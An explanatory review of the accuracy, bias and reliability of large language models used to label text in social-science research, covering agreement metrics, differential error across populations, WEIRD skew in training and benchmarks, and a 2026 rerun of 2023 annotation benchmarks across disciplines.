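# Bias and Reliability of Language-Model Annotation Across Social-Science Fields and Underrepresented Populations

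## What language-model annotation is and why its errors may be unequal

Annotation, which social scientists also call coding, means giving every text in a collection a label from a fixed set so that a researcher can count and compare the texts. A political scientist might label each of ten thousand parliamentary speeches by whether it is about taxes, then compare how often each party raises the subject. People used to label every text by hand, or label part of the collection and train a program on those labels to do the rest. Since about 2023, a growing number of researchers have instead used large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which they instruct in ordinary English. The labels then go into the analysis as data, including any mistakes. Both the number of mistakes and which texts they affect matter. A model might label one discipline's concepts well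 and another's badly, or label some people's words more accurately than other people's.

Empathy is a good example because most people think they can recognise it. In *Can Large Language Models Transform Computational Social Science?*, Ziems, Held and colleagues (2023) tested models on, among other things, conversations from TalkLife, an online platform where people in distress post and others reply. Clinical psychologists had labelled the replies for "exploration", the part of empathy that involves trying to learn more about the other person's situation. Specific questions count as strong exploration, general questions as weak exploration, and anything else as none. In one exchange, a person wrote that they had spent the day staring at a screen, too hurt to do anything. The reply began "I wish I even had the will to play games" and moved on to the replier's own daydreaming. A friendly reader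 might call that empathetic, but the label is "no exploration", which fits the definition because the replier asks nothing.

A codebook is the written set of these definitions and rules, and a construct is the concept behind a label. Törnberg (2024), in *Best Practices for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, recommends that a codebook include clear definitions, sample texts for each category and directions for ambiguous cases, so that coders, whether human or model, can label a text with little disagreement. Human coders normally label a batch, discuss their disagreements, revise the rules and repeat the process. Törnberg describes adding a model to this process in a project on populism in political messages. Comparing the model with the human coders exposed assumptions that the coders had never written down, because they shared a cultural background and took them for granted.

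A model receives its instructions as a prompt. Ziems and colleagues recommend putting the text first, then the question, then the possible labels as a lettered list, so that the model outputs a single letter. This is zero-shot labelling, because the prompt contains instructions but no labelled examples. A few-shot prompt adds a handful of examples. The older alternative is a supervised classifier, which researchers train on human-labelled examples of the task it will perform. Each new question requires a new training set, which is a large part of why zero-shot labelling appeals to people with small budgets.

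Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, compared models with human coders who had the same information. They took one concept from each of 14 published political-science studies and drew 100 texts per study. The three researchers and 13 models then labeled the texts using identical codebooks, and 165 crowd workers labeled a subset. The researchers did not discuss hard cases with each other, so they had no information that the models lacked. Apart from the oldest model, the models agreed with the humans about as well as the humans agreed with each other.

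The models did well, but as Nakamura and colleagues point out, the human coders in the comparison were weaker than a trained team would be. Training can matter a lot. In *When F1 Is Not Enough*, Tai and Li (2026) describe a codebook for how politicians claim credit for European Union summits. Coders who had gone through several rounds of training reached an agreement score of 0.78, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Independent coders who had only the published codebook reached about 0.43. The trained coders apparently knew much that was not in the codebook, and a zero-shot model has only the codebook and whatever it absorbed in its own training.

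### How common the practice is

Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026), in *Validating LLMs in social science*, collected 2,143 papers that eight leading journals published between 2022 and September 2025. Only 27, a little over 1%, measured a social concept by prompting a language model. Those 27 papers contained 50 separate measurement tasks, 47 of which were annotation, mostly zero-shot. The researchers usually used the resulting labels in their main analysis. In 29 of the 50 tasks, they gave the model no definition of the concept beyond a word or short phrase, and for 8 of the 50 they reported no validation.

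Top journals are slow to publish, so this count probably understates current use. The practice has much wider support in the methods literature. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 93 papers that test models as annotators or advise on their use, and found that 85 recommend the practice, at least under some conditions. More than half of those 85 do not address validation.

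General surveys of AI use give much higher figures, but these don't measure annotation. In Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026), 81% of 1,260 quantitative social scientists had used generative AI in research, but mainly to write analysis code and edit prose, and the survey recruited people by offering free access to an AI product. Alvero, Stoltz and colleagues surveyed sociologists and found that about a third use such tools every week, mostly for help with writing.

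### How researchers score the labels

Researchers score a model by comparing its labels with gold labels, which are human labels they treat as correct. Gold labels can be wrong, however. When Ziems and colleagues checked by hand 50 texts for which every model had missed the gold emotion label, they judged at least 18 of the gold labels to be wrong. Tai and Li add that the codebook can also be at fault, so a low score can mean that the model failed to apply a clear rule, that the rule was unclear, or that the human label does not follow from the rule, and the score alone does not show which.

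An example with invented numbers shows how the scores work. Psychologists label 100 replies from a support forum, using two labels, and find exploration in 10 of them. A model labels the same 100 replies.

| | Model: exploration | Model: none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold: exploration | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Gold: none | 2 | 88 | 90 |
| Total | 4 | 96 | 100 |

The model matches the gold label on 2 + 88 = 90 replies, so its raw accuracy is 90%, the same accuracy a program would get by answering "none" every time.

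Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a labeller finds, here 2 out of 10, or 20%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves unmarked, here 88 out of 90, or 98%. This model rarely marks a non-case by mistake, but it misses most of the true cases.

Papers from computer science more often report F1, which combines two quantities for each label. Recall is the same thing as sensitivity, 20% for "exploration". Precision is the share of the model's "exploration" labels that are right, 2 out of 4, or 50%. With $P$ for precision and $R$ for recall,

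$$F1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 0.2}{0.5 + 0.2} \approx 0.29.$$

The same calculation for the label "none" gives 0.95. Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores, about 0.62, or 62 on the usual 0-to-100 scale. It gives each label equal weight, however rare, so the poor work on the 10 interesting replies lowers the score, as it should. The program that always answers "none" scores 47.

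Cohen's kappa deals with the same trouble by subtracting the agreement that luck would produce. The psychologists say "exploration" 10% of the time and the model 4% of the time. If the two had nothing to do with each other, they would still agree on $0.10 \times 0.04 + 0.90 \times 0.96 = 0.868$ of the replies. Kappa is the agreement beyond that, as a share of the most there could be:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.90 - 0.868}{1 - 0.868} \approx 0.24.$$

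Ziems and colleagues call agreement in this range "fair" and use "moderate" starting at 0.40. The program that always answers "none" scores zero.

The same pattern appears in real data. In four of the 14 studies that Nakamura and colleagues repeated, fewer than 14% of the labels were positive. The human coders agreed on more than 85% of those texts, yet scored below 0.45 on Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa that allows for more than two coders. These low values are imprecise, because with 100 texts and a rare label, changing one label can change alpha a lot. Percent agreement and simple measures of association do not correct for chance, yet they were the most common measures in the papers that Desai and colleagues collected.

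Accuracy and macro-F1 also depend on how common a label is, which matters when comparing groups. If the model in the table kept its 20% sensitivity and 98% specificity but annotated 100 replies of which 50 contained exploration, its accuracy would fall from 90% to 59% and its macro-F1 from 62 to about 52. So a model may score lower on one group's texts than on another's because it handles those texts worse, or only because the label is more or less common among them. Calculating sensitivity and specificity separately for each group helps to tell these explanations apart.

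### Random, systematic and differential error

Random errors have no pattern and add noise to a study. For example, rewording the prompt might change a model's answer on a borderline text in either direction.

Systematic error skews results in one direction. The model in the table marks 4 replies as exploring where the psychologists marked 10, and labelling a million more replies would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error. Ziems and colleagues found a real case when they asked models to sort veiled hate speech into types. Two OpenAI models greatly overused the category "stereotype". The definition required a text to tie a group to a particular characteristic, but the models tended to apply the label to any text that named a group. Of the false positives the researchers examined, 86% contained an identity term.

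Differential error is error whose rate differs between the groups a researcher wants to compare. Suppose two communities each write 100 replies, and 10 from each contain exploration. A model finds 8 of the 10 in the first community and 4 of the 10 in the second, with no false alarms. The researcher will report that the first community explores twice as much, when the two explore equally often. The overall sensitivity of 60% hides the gap in detection between the communities. Error that is the same for every group can bias a total, but differential error can also create a false difference between groups, hide a real one or reverse its direction.

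If a model mistakes the naming of an identity for stereotyping, people who often write about their own identity will be wrongly flagged more often than people who seldom mention theirs. Ziems and colleagues documented this mistake, which could cause such a disparity, but did not test whether it does.

### WEIRD populations and the two questions of 2023

Researchers who worry that language models suit some people's language better than others' usually borrow the term "WEIRD" from psychology. Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) introduced it in *The weirdest people in the world?* to describe people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. They cited a count showing that 96% of the people studied in leading psychology journals from 2003 to 2007 came from Western industrialised countries, which hold about 12% of the world's population, and that 68% came from the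 United States. Many of the participants were undergraduates taking psychology courses.

A narrow sample would do little harm if people were much the same everywhere, or if the sample were near the middle of the human range. Henrich and colleagues reviewed comparative studies of visual perception, fairness, cooperation, moral reasoning and other topics, and concluded that WEIRD people are often outliers. They still expected to find many similarities across populations, but complained that researchers could not tell which findings were universal while they kept testing the same sort of person.

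The same reasoning applies to text. A model learns from only some people's writing, and researchers test it on only some people's writing, so good scores may not hold for everyone else. Törnberg warns that many models centre on English and the United States, which can lower their performance on other languages and cultures and bias findings from multilingual collections. Desai and colleagues connect the risk to vague prompts. If a researcher asks for "political extremism" without defining it, the model may default to one culture's meaning, and the study may then misrepresent people outside that culture. Both are reasons to expect unequal errors, though not measurements of them.

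Ziems and colleagues tested 13 models on 25 English-language benchmarks (standard sets of texts with gold labels) from across the social sciences, partly to see whether zero-shot models suit some fields better than others. They found no discipline where the models did much better or worse, though they cautioned that this result depended on which datasets they chose and how they sorted them into fields. Their models are also long out of date. Newer models are better on average, but gaps between fields can persist even when the average improves.

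They had no result on the second question, whether accuracy differs between populations. They wrote that the available data came largely from standard dialects and WEIRD populations, and that performance might well vary with the demographics of the people under study. With these datasets they were "unable to perform a systematic analysis" of such differences, and they left the cross-cultural use of models to future work. One of their benchmarks consisted of Indian English, but its task was to spot grammatical features, such as the missing preposition in "Two years I stayed alone". Performance on that task does not measure how well a model interprets what speakers mean.

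## Checking whose text the models and benchmarks contain

Ziems and colleagues could not compare populations because they lacked the necessary texts. A researcher testing how well a model labels the words of people in rural Kenya, for instance, will probably have the same problem. Rural Kenyans may be missing from the model's training text, the people whose feedback developers used to tune it, the benchmarks researchers used to score it, and the people who supplied the gold labels. Gaps in the training text or the feedback can cause labelling errors, while gaps in the benchmarks or among the gold labellers mostly prevent people from noticing those errors.

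### The text a model learns from

During pretraining, a model first learns language by predicting words in an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web. If the collection contains little of a community's writing, the model sees few examples of how its members use words and may fall back on a more common meaning. For example, someone in Kenya might answer a friend's bad news with "pole sana", Swahili for "very sorry". A model that had seen almost no Swahili could read "pole" as the English noun and miss the sympathy. Large current models handle this phrase, but Kenya has dozens of languages, and a model could make the same mistake in one that is seldom written.

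When a developer has published the training text, a researcher can count the documents in each language and search for the community's place names and expressions. Counting languages is a crude check because a Nairobi newspaper and a Texan's blog both count as English. Neither check is usually possible for commercial models. Ziems and colleagues point out that researchers often don't know how companies chose and filtered the training text, so they cannot trace a bias to it.

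The remaining evidence is indirect. *Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) argues that people outside WEIRD societies are less likely to be literate, to use the internet and to write where AI companies can easily collect the text. These are good reasons to expect a skew in the training text, though not a measurement of it.

Qi, Papyshev and colleagues, in *Whose Values Prevail?* (2025), used three internet statistics as stand-ins for a country's share of the training text: its number of internet users, the percentage of its people who are online, and a rating of internet freedom, which covers censorship and obstacles to access. They then tested whether these could explain why GPT-3.5 Instruct, an older OpenAI model, gave survey answers closer to those of people in rich and Western countries. The number of users was unrelated to how close the answers were. Internet freedom accounted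 for part of the pattern, but the direct link between wealth and closeness was at least twice as strong as the part that ran through internet freedom. Unbalanced training text may therefore be one cause, but these stand-ins can't show how much it contributes.

### The people who tune it

After pretraining, developers usually ask people to rate a model's outputs and then train the model to produce what the raters prefer. This can make the model a better annotator. In Ziems and colleagues' tests, two OpenAI models tuned this way scored 3.5 points higher on average than a predecessor that wasn't.

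The raters also judge what is rude or harmful by their own standards, which differ between societies. If most of them find blunt requests rude, the model may label a blunt request "impolite" even when it comes from a place where people ordinarily talk that way. This mechanism is plausible but hard to test from outside. Qi and colleagues suspected that feedback contributed to the bias they found, but they lacked the information about the feedback process needed to check.

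Tuning can also make a model refuse to answer. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) put survey questions to 12 models. Llama 3.1 8B declined to answer questions about homosexuality or abortion however they worded the prompt. If a model refuses to label texts on such subjects, researchers will lose more data from communities that discuss them more.

Researchers can at least count the missing labels for each group. Baumann and colleagues counted unusable outputs by task and model, and the share for veiled hate speech ranged from zero to 24%. They attribute these outputs to models not following instructions, so some may not be refusals, but the texts still end up without labels.

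### The benchmark texts: a worked inventory

Benchmarks are easier to check because their texts are mostly public. The table below covers the 20 labelling tasks from Ziems and colleagues, but not their five tasks in which models write explanations or summaries. It also covers the 21 datasets that Baumann and colleagues used to study how labelling errors affect research conclusions. The table counts a country only if a dataset's description links its texts to that country.

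| | Ziems and colleagues (20 tasks) | Baumann and colleagues (21 datasets) |
|---|---|---|
| **Kind of text** | | |
| Social media and other online communities | 12 | 9 |
| News articles and headlines | 3 | 5 |
| Manifestos, bills and political advertisements | 0 | 4 |
| Essays, stories and survey answers | 1 | 2 |
| Books and films | 2 | 0 |
| Other | 2 | 1 |
| **Country** | | |
| United States | 3 | 6 |
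| United Kingdom | 0 | 3 |
| India | 1 | 0 |
| Several countries | 0 | 1 |
| None given | 16 | 11 |

All 20 tasks are in English. Judging by their descriptions, the 21 datasets are also almost entirely in English. One contains party manifestos from several countries, translated into English. Another originally had 500 tweets, 339 of them in English. Baumann and colleagues used 411, so at least 72 of those were in other languages. They don't give the language or country for a set of politicians' tweets, although their link leads to a folder named "countries".

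The real American share is higher than the table shows, because some of the datasets marked "None given" contain American texts. One consists of news stories checked by PolitiFact, an American organisation, or by GossipCop. Another contains tweets labelled by whether they support repealing Section 230, a US law.

Five collections appear on both lists: tweets from US hate groups, American news articles, fact-checked headlines, Reddit jokes and requests between Wikipedia editors. Good scores on both lists are therefore partly the same result counted twice. A model may also have been trained on the answers, since public benchmarks can end up in the training text, and Ziems and colleagues warn that this would inflate the scores. It would not inflate scores on a researcher's own unpublished interviews.

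Neither set of descriptions mentions Kenya or any other African country. Some of the people posting on Twitter or Reddit may well be Kenyan, but probably few are. Ziems and colleagues used at most 500 texts per task. If one writer in a hundred were Kenyan, a task would include at most about five texts by Kenyans, and people in Nairobi would probably have written most of those.

Someone studying rural Kenya can still learn a little from these benchmarks. If a model cannot apply a set of categories to plain English posts, it probably won't do better on translated interviews. But a good score would not show that the model can label Swahili, speech that switches between languages, or spoken answers to an interviewer's questions. Neither list includes a set of research interviews. Some of the categories also would not transfer. For example, the hate-speech labels come from a study of US hate groups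 and include "white grievance".

To compare errors between groups, a researcher also has to know who wrote each text, but that information is often missing. For the politicians' tweets, Baumann and colleagues used software to guess each author's gender from their first name, and these guesses may be less reliable for some countries' names than for others.

The wider literature has similar gaps. *Missing the Margins* (Sen, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 211 papers that examine language models and demographic groups. Only 11% were about labelling or analysing content; most concerned advice or simulated people. The United States was the subject of 42% of the papers, and 36% did not define a target population. Just one focused on African American English. Papers that judged models to be representative were less likely to include genders beyond men and women (11%, against 22% of all the papers)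 or a diverse set of racial groups (24%, against 35%). Some of their favourable conclusions may therefore result from the narrower range of groups they studied.

### The people who supplied the gold labels

If the gold labellers misread a community's texts, a model that makes the same mistake will score well and one that reads them correctly will lose points, so it matters who the labellers were. Baumann and colleagues describe the labellers of each dataset but give a country for only five of the 21. Crowd workers in the United States labelled four, and native English speakers from India labelled the fifth, a set of Reddit comments sorted by emotion. For most of the others, they give a role, such as "trained research assistants" or "expert coders".

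As the Indian labellers show, a mismatch can run in either direction. An English speaker in Delhi may miss a joke about American football as easily as an American may miss one about cricket.

Sometimes a dataset's labels come from whoever happened to vote online. The humour dataset counts a joke as funny if it got more than 200 upvotes on Reddit, so a joke that most Kenyans find hilarious would count as unfunny if Reddit users ignored it.

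Cleaning the labels can narrow the range of judgements further. Baumann and colleagues dropped texts on which the labellers disagreed. They kept an emotion label only if at least three people had read the comment and all agreed, and a label for an opinion about climate change only if at least five of eight people agreed. This suited their purpose, because they wanted a standard they could treat as free of error. But texts that people from different backgrounds read differently are among the most likely to be removed, so the scores are weak evidence of how models handle them.

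Ziems and colleagues faced a similar choice when they needed people to rank model-written explanations. In a pilot, crowd workers' judgements varied a lot, partly because of cultural differences, so the researchers did the ranking themselves. This made the judgements more consistent but drew them from fewer kinds of people.

### "Which Humans?" and the replies

Much of the evidence about models and culture comes from a different kind of test, in which the model answers survey questions itself. In *Which Humans?*, Atari and colleagues gave an OpenAI GPT model questions from the World Values Survey, which covers subjects such as religion, family, trust and politics. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and compared the model's answers with those of 94,278 people in 65 nations across 262 variables.

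They correlated the model's answers with the average human answers in each nation to get a similarity score. They then compared those scores with an existing measure of cultural distance from the United States, available for 49 of the nations. The correlation was −0.70, meaning that the more a country differed culturally from the United States, the less the model's answers resembled those of its people. The closest matches were the United States and Uruguay, and the most distant included Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan.

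Later researchers have mostly found a similar lean. Nguyen and Ahmad tried to place 12 models on a map of cultural values drawn from surveys in 88 countries. Two refused too many questions to be placed, but the other ten, including four Chinese models, all landed in the half associated with self-expression, as earlier GPT models had. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) questioned a model in several languages and found that its moral judgements still matched public opinion best in WEIRD countries. More encouragingly, *Beyond WEIRD* reports that simulated people created with GPT-4 gave answers reasonably similar to those of real people in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as well as in the United States, although the correlations tended to be weaker outside the United States.

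Qi and colleagues tried to separate the five traits that "WEIRD" combines. Across 64 countries and territories, national wealth was the strongest predictor of how closely the model's answers matched people's. Being Western also predicted a closer match, though this result was barely statistically significant. The model matched people in East Asia and Russia relatively closely. None of these studies tested whether the same pattern holds for labelling, but if it does, good results on Japanese or Chinese texts would be weak evidence that a model can label Kenyan texts well.

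Other researchers doubt that the survey answers mean much. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* covers 43 models, which tended to favour whichever option was labelled "A". When the options appeared in random order, the models answered almost at random. A model that answers at random will most resemble the group whose opinions are most evenly spread, whatever that group's culture. *Machine Bias. How Do Generative Language Models Answer Opinion Polls?* (2025) reports strong biases that vary randomly from topic to topic, which is hard to reconcile with a consistent lean towards WEIRD values.

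Small changes in how a question is asked also shift models' answers. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for the text of an answer instead of its number. The answers often shifted by more than the typical difference between the 15 countries in their data. According to *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025), a model's answers are also less consistent with one another than repeated samples of human answers are, particularly outside English.

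Nguyen and Ahmad put a number on the problem. For each model and question, they calculated

$$\text{noise-to-signal ratio} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}} + \sigma_{\text{prompt}}}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}}.$$

The numerator of the ratio adds how much a model's answers vary when a researcher repeats the same prompt to how much they vary when the researcher rewords it. The denominator is how much the average answers vary between models. The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases (42%). Changing the tone of the prompt moved one model 2.4 units on the map, about as far as some countries are from each other.

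This is compatible with a general Western lean. The "signal" in the ratio is the spread between models, so a high value means that answers to the question don't reliably distinguish one model from another. All of the models can still be on the same side of the map. The broad lean therefore seems real to me in aggregate for the models tested, but the exact position of any single model does not. None of these researchers tested today's leading models.

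### Why survey answers don't settle the matter

Even a strong lean in a model's survey answers would not show that it mislabels text, because a survey question asks for the model's own opinion, while annotation requires it to identify what someone else wrote. An atheist can correctly label a sermon as opposing divorce, and a model that rates abortion as justifiable can likewise recognise that a speaker opposes it. Conversely, a model whose answers exactly matched the Kenyan averages might still be unable to read an interview in Kikuyu.

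The model's own leanings are more likely to matter when the codebook leaves a judgement to the coder. For example, a coder's culture affects whether they judge a request to be polite much more than whether they judge a speech to mention taxes. Another of Atari and colleagues' tests is closer to this kind of work. They gave the model sets of three words, such as "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", and asked which two were most closely related. People in WEIRD societies tend to pair hair with beard because both belong to the same category, while people elsewhere more often pair hair with shampoo because shampoo is used on hair. The model's choices were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland.

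If a researcher asks such a model to group interview excerpts by theme without defining the themes, the groupings might seem odd to the people interviewed. A clear codebook should reduce this risk, but Desai and colleagues found that researchers often give the model no real definition.

Testing whether models' survey answers predict their labelling errors would require measuring both in the same models, using texts from many countries and gold labels from people who know those places. None of the survey studies above did this, and the two benchmark lists do not contain the texts needed to do it.

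### Untested does not mean inaccurate

If a benchmark contains no Kenyan texts, nobody has used it to test the model on Kenyans. The model might do well or badly on their texts, and a high average score on other people's texts does not show which.

A few texts are not much better than none. Suppose a benchmark did include ten Kenyan replies that truly showed exploration, and a model found eight of them. The model's measured sensitivity would be 80%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 44% to 97%, so the model might find nearly all such replies or miss more than half of them.

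A researcher who mistakes a lack of evidence for a bad result may assume that the model will fail and leave the Kenyan interviews out of the study. The next researcher then has even less Kenyan text to test a model on.

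## Comparing accuracy across fields of social science

Fields are easier to compare than populations, because public benchmarks already cover tasks from several disciplines. Ziems and colleagues used such benchmarks in their 2023 test. They assigned each labelling task to the one discipline where they thought it mattered most, then plotted the macro-F1 scores by field. The scores overlapped heavily, so a researcher could have predicted very little about a model's performance on a task from its field alone. In political science, the best score was 77.4 for spotting misinformation in news headlines but only 32.3 for sorting veiled hate speech into six types. In psychology, it was 70.8 for emotion and 35.9 for empathy.

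As they warned, the result depends on which tasks they chose and how they sorted them by discipline. The sorting was a problem because many of the tasks belong to more than one discipline. In their own survey of the social sciences, they assign hate speech to political science and sociology, and emotion to those two fields and psychology.

Agreement with the gold labels varied just as much. The best model for each task reached a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.40 on 8 of the 17 tasks, and agreement was poor on 5 others. The best model's kappa was 0.04 for empathy and 0.55 for the misinformation headlines, slightly higher than the 0.51 that the dataset's creators reported between their human labellers.

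### The same tasks in 2026

In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) reran 18 of these tasks in September 2026 on 19 language models, including Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, three versions of GPT-5.6 and several models that anyone can download. They used the same texts, gold labels and prompts as in 2023, but added a line to the prompts asking each model to state its confidence. They ran the OpenAI and Gemini models at a low reasoning setting, so those models might do better at a higher one.

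The researchers were mainly interested in a new type of system called a decision model, which takes a text and a list of labels and returns a probability for each label instead of writing an answer. The first commercial one, Jev, labelled all 7,977 texts for $0.21, compared with $0.34 to $62.99 for the language models. But it was less accurate, scoring below the best language model on 14 of the 15 tasks in the main comparison, with a median shortfall of 11.6 points across all 15.

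The table shows 17 of the 18 tasks, omitting one on Indian English grammar. The grouping roughly follows the survey by Ziems and colleagues, but other groupings would be just as defensible. The "supervised" column gives the 2023 scores of RoBERTa-large, an older and much smaller model that Ziems and colleagues trained separately on human-labelled examples of each task.

| Task | Labels | Random guessing | Best zero-shot, 2023 | Best language model, 2026 | Supervised, 2023 |
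|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Political science** | | | | | |
| Misinformation in headlines | 2 | 50.0 | 77.4 | 83.9 | 81.6 |
| Ideology of news articles | 3 | 33.3 | 51.5 | 82.6 | 85.1 |
| Stance on Donald Trump | 3 | 33.3 | 76.0 | 75.8 | 36.1 |
| Ideology of single sentences | 3 | 33.3 | 60.0 | 65.3 | 64.8 |
| Type of veiled hate speech | 6 | 16.7 | 32.3 | 59.7 | 62.5 |
| **Psychology** | | | | | |
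| Persuasion strategy in requests | 7 | 14.3 | 56.4 | 72.4 | 52.0 |
| Humour | 2 | 49.5 | 61.3 | 69.3 | 73.1 |
| Politeness | 3 | 33.3 | 59.7 | 67.8 | 75.8 |
| Emotion | 6 | 16.7 | 70.8 | 61.9 | 71.6 |
| Empathy (exploration) | 3 | 33.3 | 35.9 | 31.4 | 71.6 |
| **Sociology** | | | | | |
| Whether an argument persuaded | 2 | 50.0 | 53.9 | 75.0 | 33.3 |
| Role of a comment in a discussion | 7 | 14.3 | 50.6 | 71.1 | 49.6 |
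| Whether a Wikipedia editor is an administrator | 2 | 49.5 | 56.9 | 71.1 | 72.7 |
| Whether a conversation will turn toxic | 2 | 50.0 | 55.4 | 63.0 | 64.6 |
| **Linguistics and literature** | | | | | |
| Figurative language | 4 | 25.0 | 62.3 | 92.5 | 99.2 |
| Whether a word has the same meaning in two texts | 2 | 50.0 | 56.9 | 84.9 | 62.3 |
| Film character types | 114 | – | 44.9 | 26.2 | – |

The table omits the random score for film characters because the published figure, 36.9, can't be right. Guessing among 114 options would score far lower. The figure is identical to GPT-3.5's score on the same task, so somebody probably copied the wrong number.

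Scores rose on 13 of the 17 tasks, but the differences within fields remain large. In political science, the gap between the misinformation and hate speech scores shrank from 45 points to 24. In psychology, the gap between the emotion and empathy scores shrank only from 35 points to 31, and both scores fell.

Average scores from 2026 are not a reliable way to rank the fields, because each field has only four or five tasks and the ranking depends largely on which ones are included. The averages are 73.5 for political science, 70.1 for sociology and 60.6 for psychology. Psychology's average rises to 67.9 without the empathy task. It falls to 46.7 with only emotion and empathy, the two psychology tasks that Ziems and colleagues discuss in their comparison of fields.

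The choice of model can matter more than the field. All 19 language models scored between 78.7 and 83.9 on misinformation, so a researcher could sensibly pick the cheapest, but their scores on the ideology of news articles ranged from 46.0 to 82.6. Six models came first on at least one of the 18 tasks, and Gemini 3.8 Flash came first most often, on seven.

### Supervised classifiers still compete

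RoBERTa-large beat the best 2026 language model on 9 of the 17 tasks where it has a published score (a count that includes Indian English but not film characters). Ibrahim and Zaki conclude that zero-shot labelling still offers convenience and coverage more than accuracy. This is a fair reading of the count, but the score margins are more informative.

The older method won five of its nine tasks by less than four points: humour, hate speech, administrators, toxicity and news ideology. These five are close to ties, because each task has at most 500 texts and Ibrahim and Zaki's 95% confidence intervals for differences between pairs of models usually extend three to six points either way. The older method won clearly on figurative language, politeness and emotion, and most clearly on empathy, where it led by 40 points.

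Some of the language models' wins also show little about how they would compare with a properly trained classifier, because the classifier they beat, RoBERTa-large, had probably failed to train. When two labels are equally common, a program that gives every text the same label gets a macro-F1 of 33.3. RoBERTa-large scored exactly that on whether an argument persuaded someone, so it was probably doing the same. On stance it scored 36.1, barely better than guessing.

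The comparison also favours the language models in one respect, because it picks the best of 19 for each task after seeing the results, which a researcher starting a new project can't do. Someone who had used Gemini 3.8 Flash for everything would have scored below the 2023 classifiers on 10 of the 17 tasks instead of 9. But they would not have needed any training labels, and for many projects that is worth losing a few points of accuracy.

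### Why some tasks are harder

In 2023, Ziems and colleagues suspected that the complexity of the text affected performance more than the discipline did. Scores were near or below 50 on all of their whole-document tasks, and the researchers thought the models had difficulty with long texts containing many ideas and events.

The newer results mostly undermine this explanation. The score for the ideology of news articles rose from GPT-4's 51.5 to 82.6, 17 points higher than the best score for single sentences. A full article contains more clues than a sentence, so a model that can use them all may classify it more accurately. The two datasets also define ideology differently, so I wouldn't read much into the exact gap. Long texts may still be harder for weaker models, since the 19 scores on the article task varied widely.

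Scores fell, however, on the other document task in the rerun, in which models use film characters' lines to match them to types such as the coward or the absent-minded professor. GPT-4 had scored 44.9, and the best model in 2026 scored 26.2. The problem might be the 114 options. Ziems and colleagues list large label sets among the difficulties that social science poses for language models.

Among tasks with two to seven labels, however, the number of labels makes little difference. The best 2026 scores average 74.5 on the six tasks with two labels and 71.5 on the five tasks with four to seven. The highest score, 92.5, is on a task with four. The low scores on film characters may be partly due to the answer format. When Ibrahim and Zaki made Gemini 3.8 Flash choose from a fixed list instead of writing freely, its score on that task rose from 24.3 to 35.8, while its median across the main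 tasks barely changed. The task has only 114 texts, so the estimate of this increase is imprecise.

The tasks also differ in whether the text contains the answer. For toxicity, a model is given the first two messages of a conversation between Wikipedia editors and must predict whether anyone will be abusive later. For identifying administrators, it must predict from an editor's comments whether that person holds the job. For persuasion, it must predict whether the reader of an argument later said that the argument had changed their mind. A careful human would get many of these wrong too. The supervised classifier scored only 64.6 on toxicity, even after training on examples.

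Three of the four sociology tasks in the table are of this kind. Their scores are weak evidence of how well models can label what sociologists usually ask coders to label, such as whether a speaker mentions losing a job. They may also make sociology look harder for language models than it is.

### Expert definitions and the empathy problem

Another explanation Ziems and colleagues gave for the low scores is that experts often give ordinary words special meanings, while a model may apply the ordinary meaning it learned from the web. This could explain why the older OpenAI models overused "stereotype" in the hate-speech data, since it is an everyday word, unlike a technical category such as "white grievance".

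If specialised definitions are a barrier, newer models have overcome much of it. The hate speech definitions are as specialised as before, but the best score rose from 32.3 to 59.7, within three points of the supervised classifier. Scores varied widely between models. Mistral Medium scored only 17.8, more because it failed to give a usable answer on 368 of 498 texts than because it misunderstood the categories. About three quarters of the unparseable answers in the rerun came from the hate speech task.

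Ibrahim and Zaki write that they excluded unusable answers, but their accuracy figures only work if they counted those answers as wrong. Gemini 3.8 Flash labelled 279 of the 498 texts correctly and gave 24 unusable answers. Its reported accuracy is 56.0%, which is 279 out of 498. Excluding the 24 would have made it 58.9%. The difference hardly matters for the best model, Opus 5, which gave only five unusable answers.

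No model seems to have done well on empathy. All 19 language models had macro-F1 scores between 20.6 and 31.4, below the 33.3 expected from random guessing. The 14 decision models, including Jev, did little better, with a top score of 35.7. The best language model's accuracy was slightly above chance, at 39% against 33%, but its macro-F1 was lower because the models gave nearly everything the same label.

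Clinical psychologists had labelled equal numbers of the 498 replies as strong exploration, weak exploration and no exploration. Gemini 3.8 Flash labelled about 420 of them "no exploration". It identified 7 of the 166 strong replies and 25 of the 166 weak ones. It also did no better than ChatGPT had in 2023. When Ibrahim and Zaki compared the two models' answers to the same texts, Gemini got 68 right that ChatGPT had got wrong, and 72 wrong that ChatGPT had got right. For the ideology of news articles, the corresponding numbers were 131 and 13.

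This result fits the idea that expert definitions are hard for models, since people don't normally define empathy as asking questions. It is still strange, because the definition is simple and a model that scores 92.5 on identifying figurative language should be able to tell whether a reply asks a question.

Ziems and colleagues showed labelled examples to six sizes of Flan, a family of open models from Google. With three examples, the largest model's score rose from 34.7 to 41.5 and one other size improved, but two got worse and two did not change. If the definition were the whole problem, the examples should have helped more. However, these were 2023 models, and newer ones might learn more from examples.

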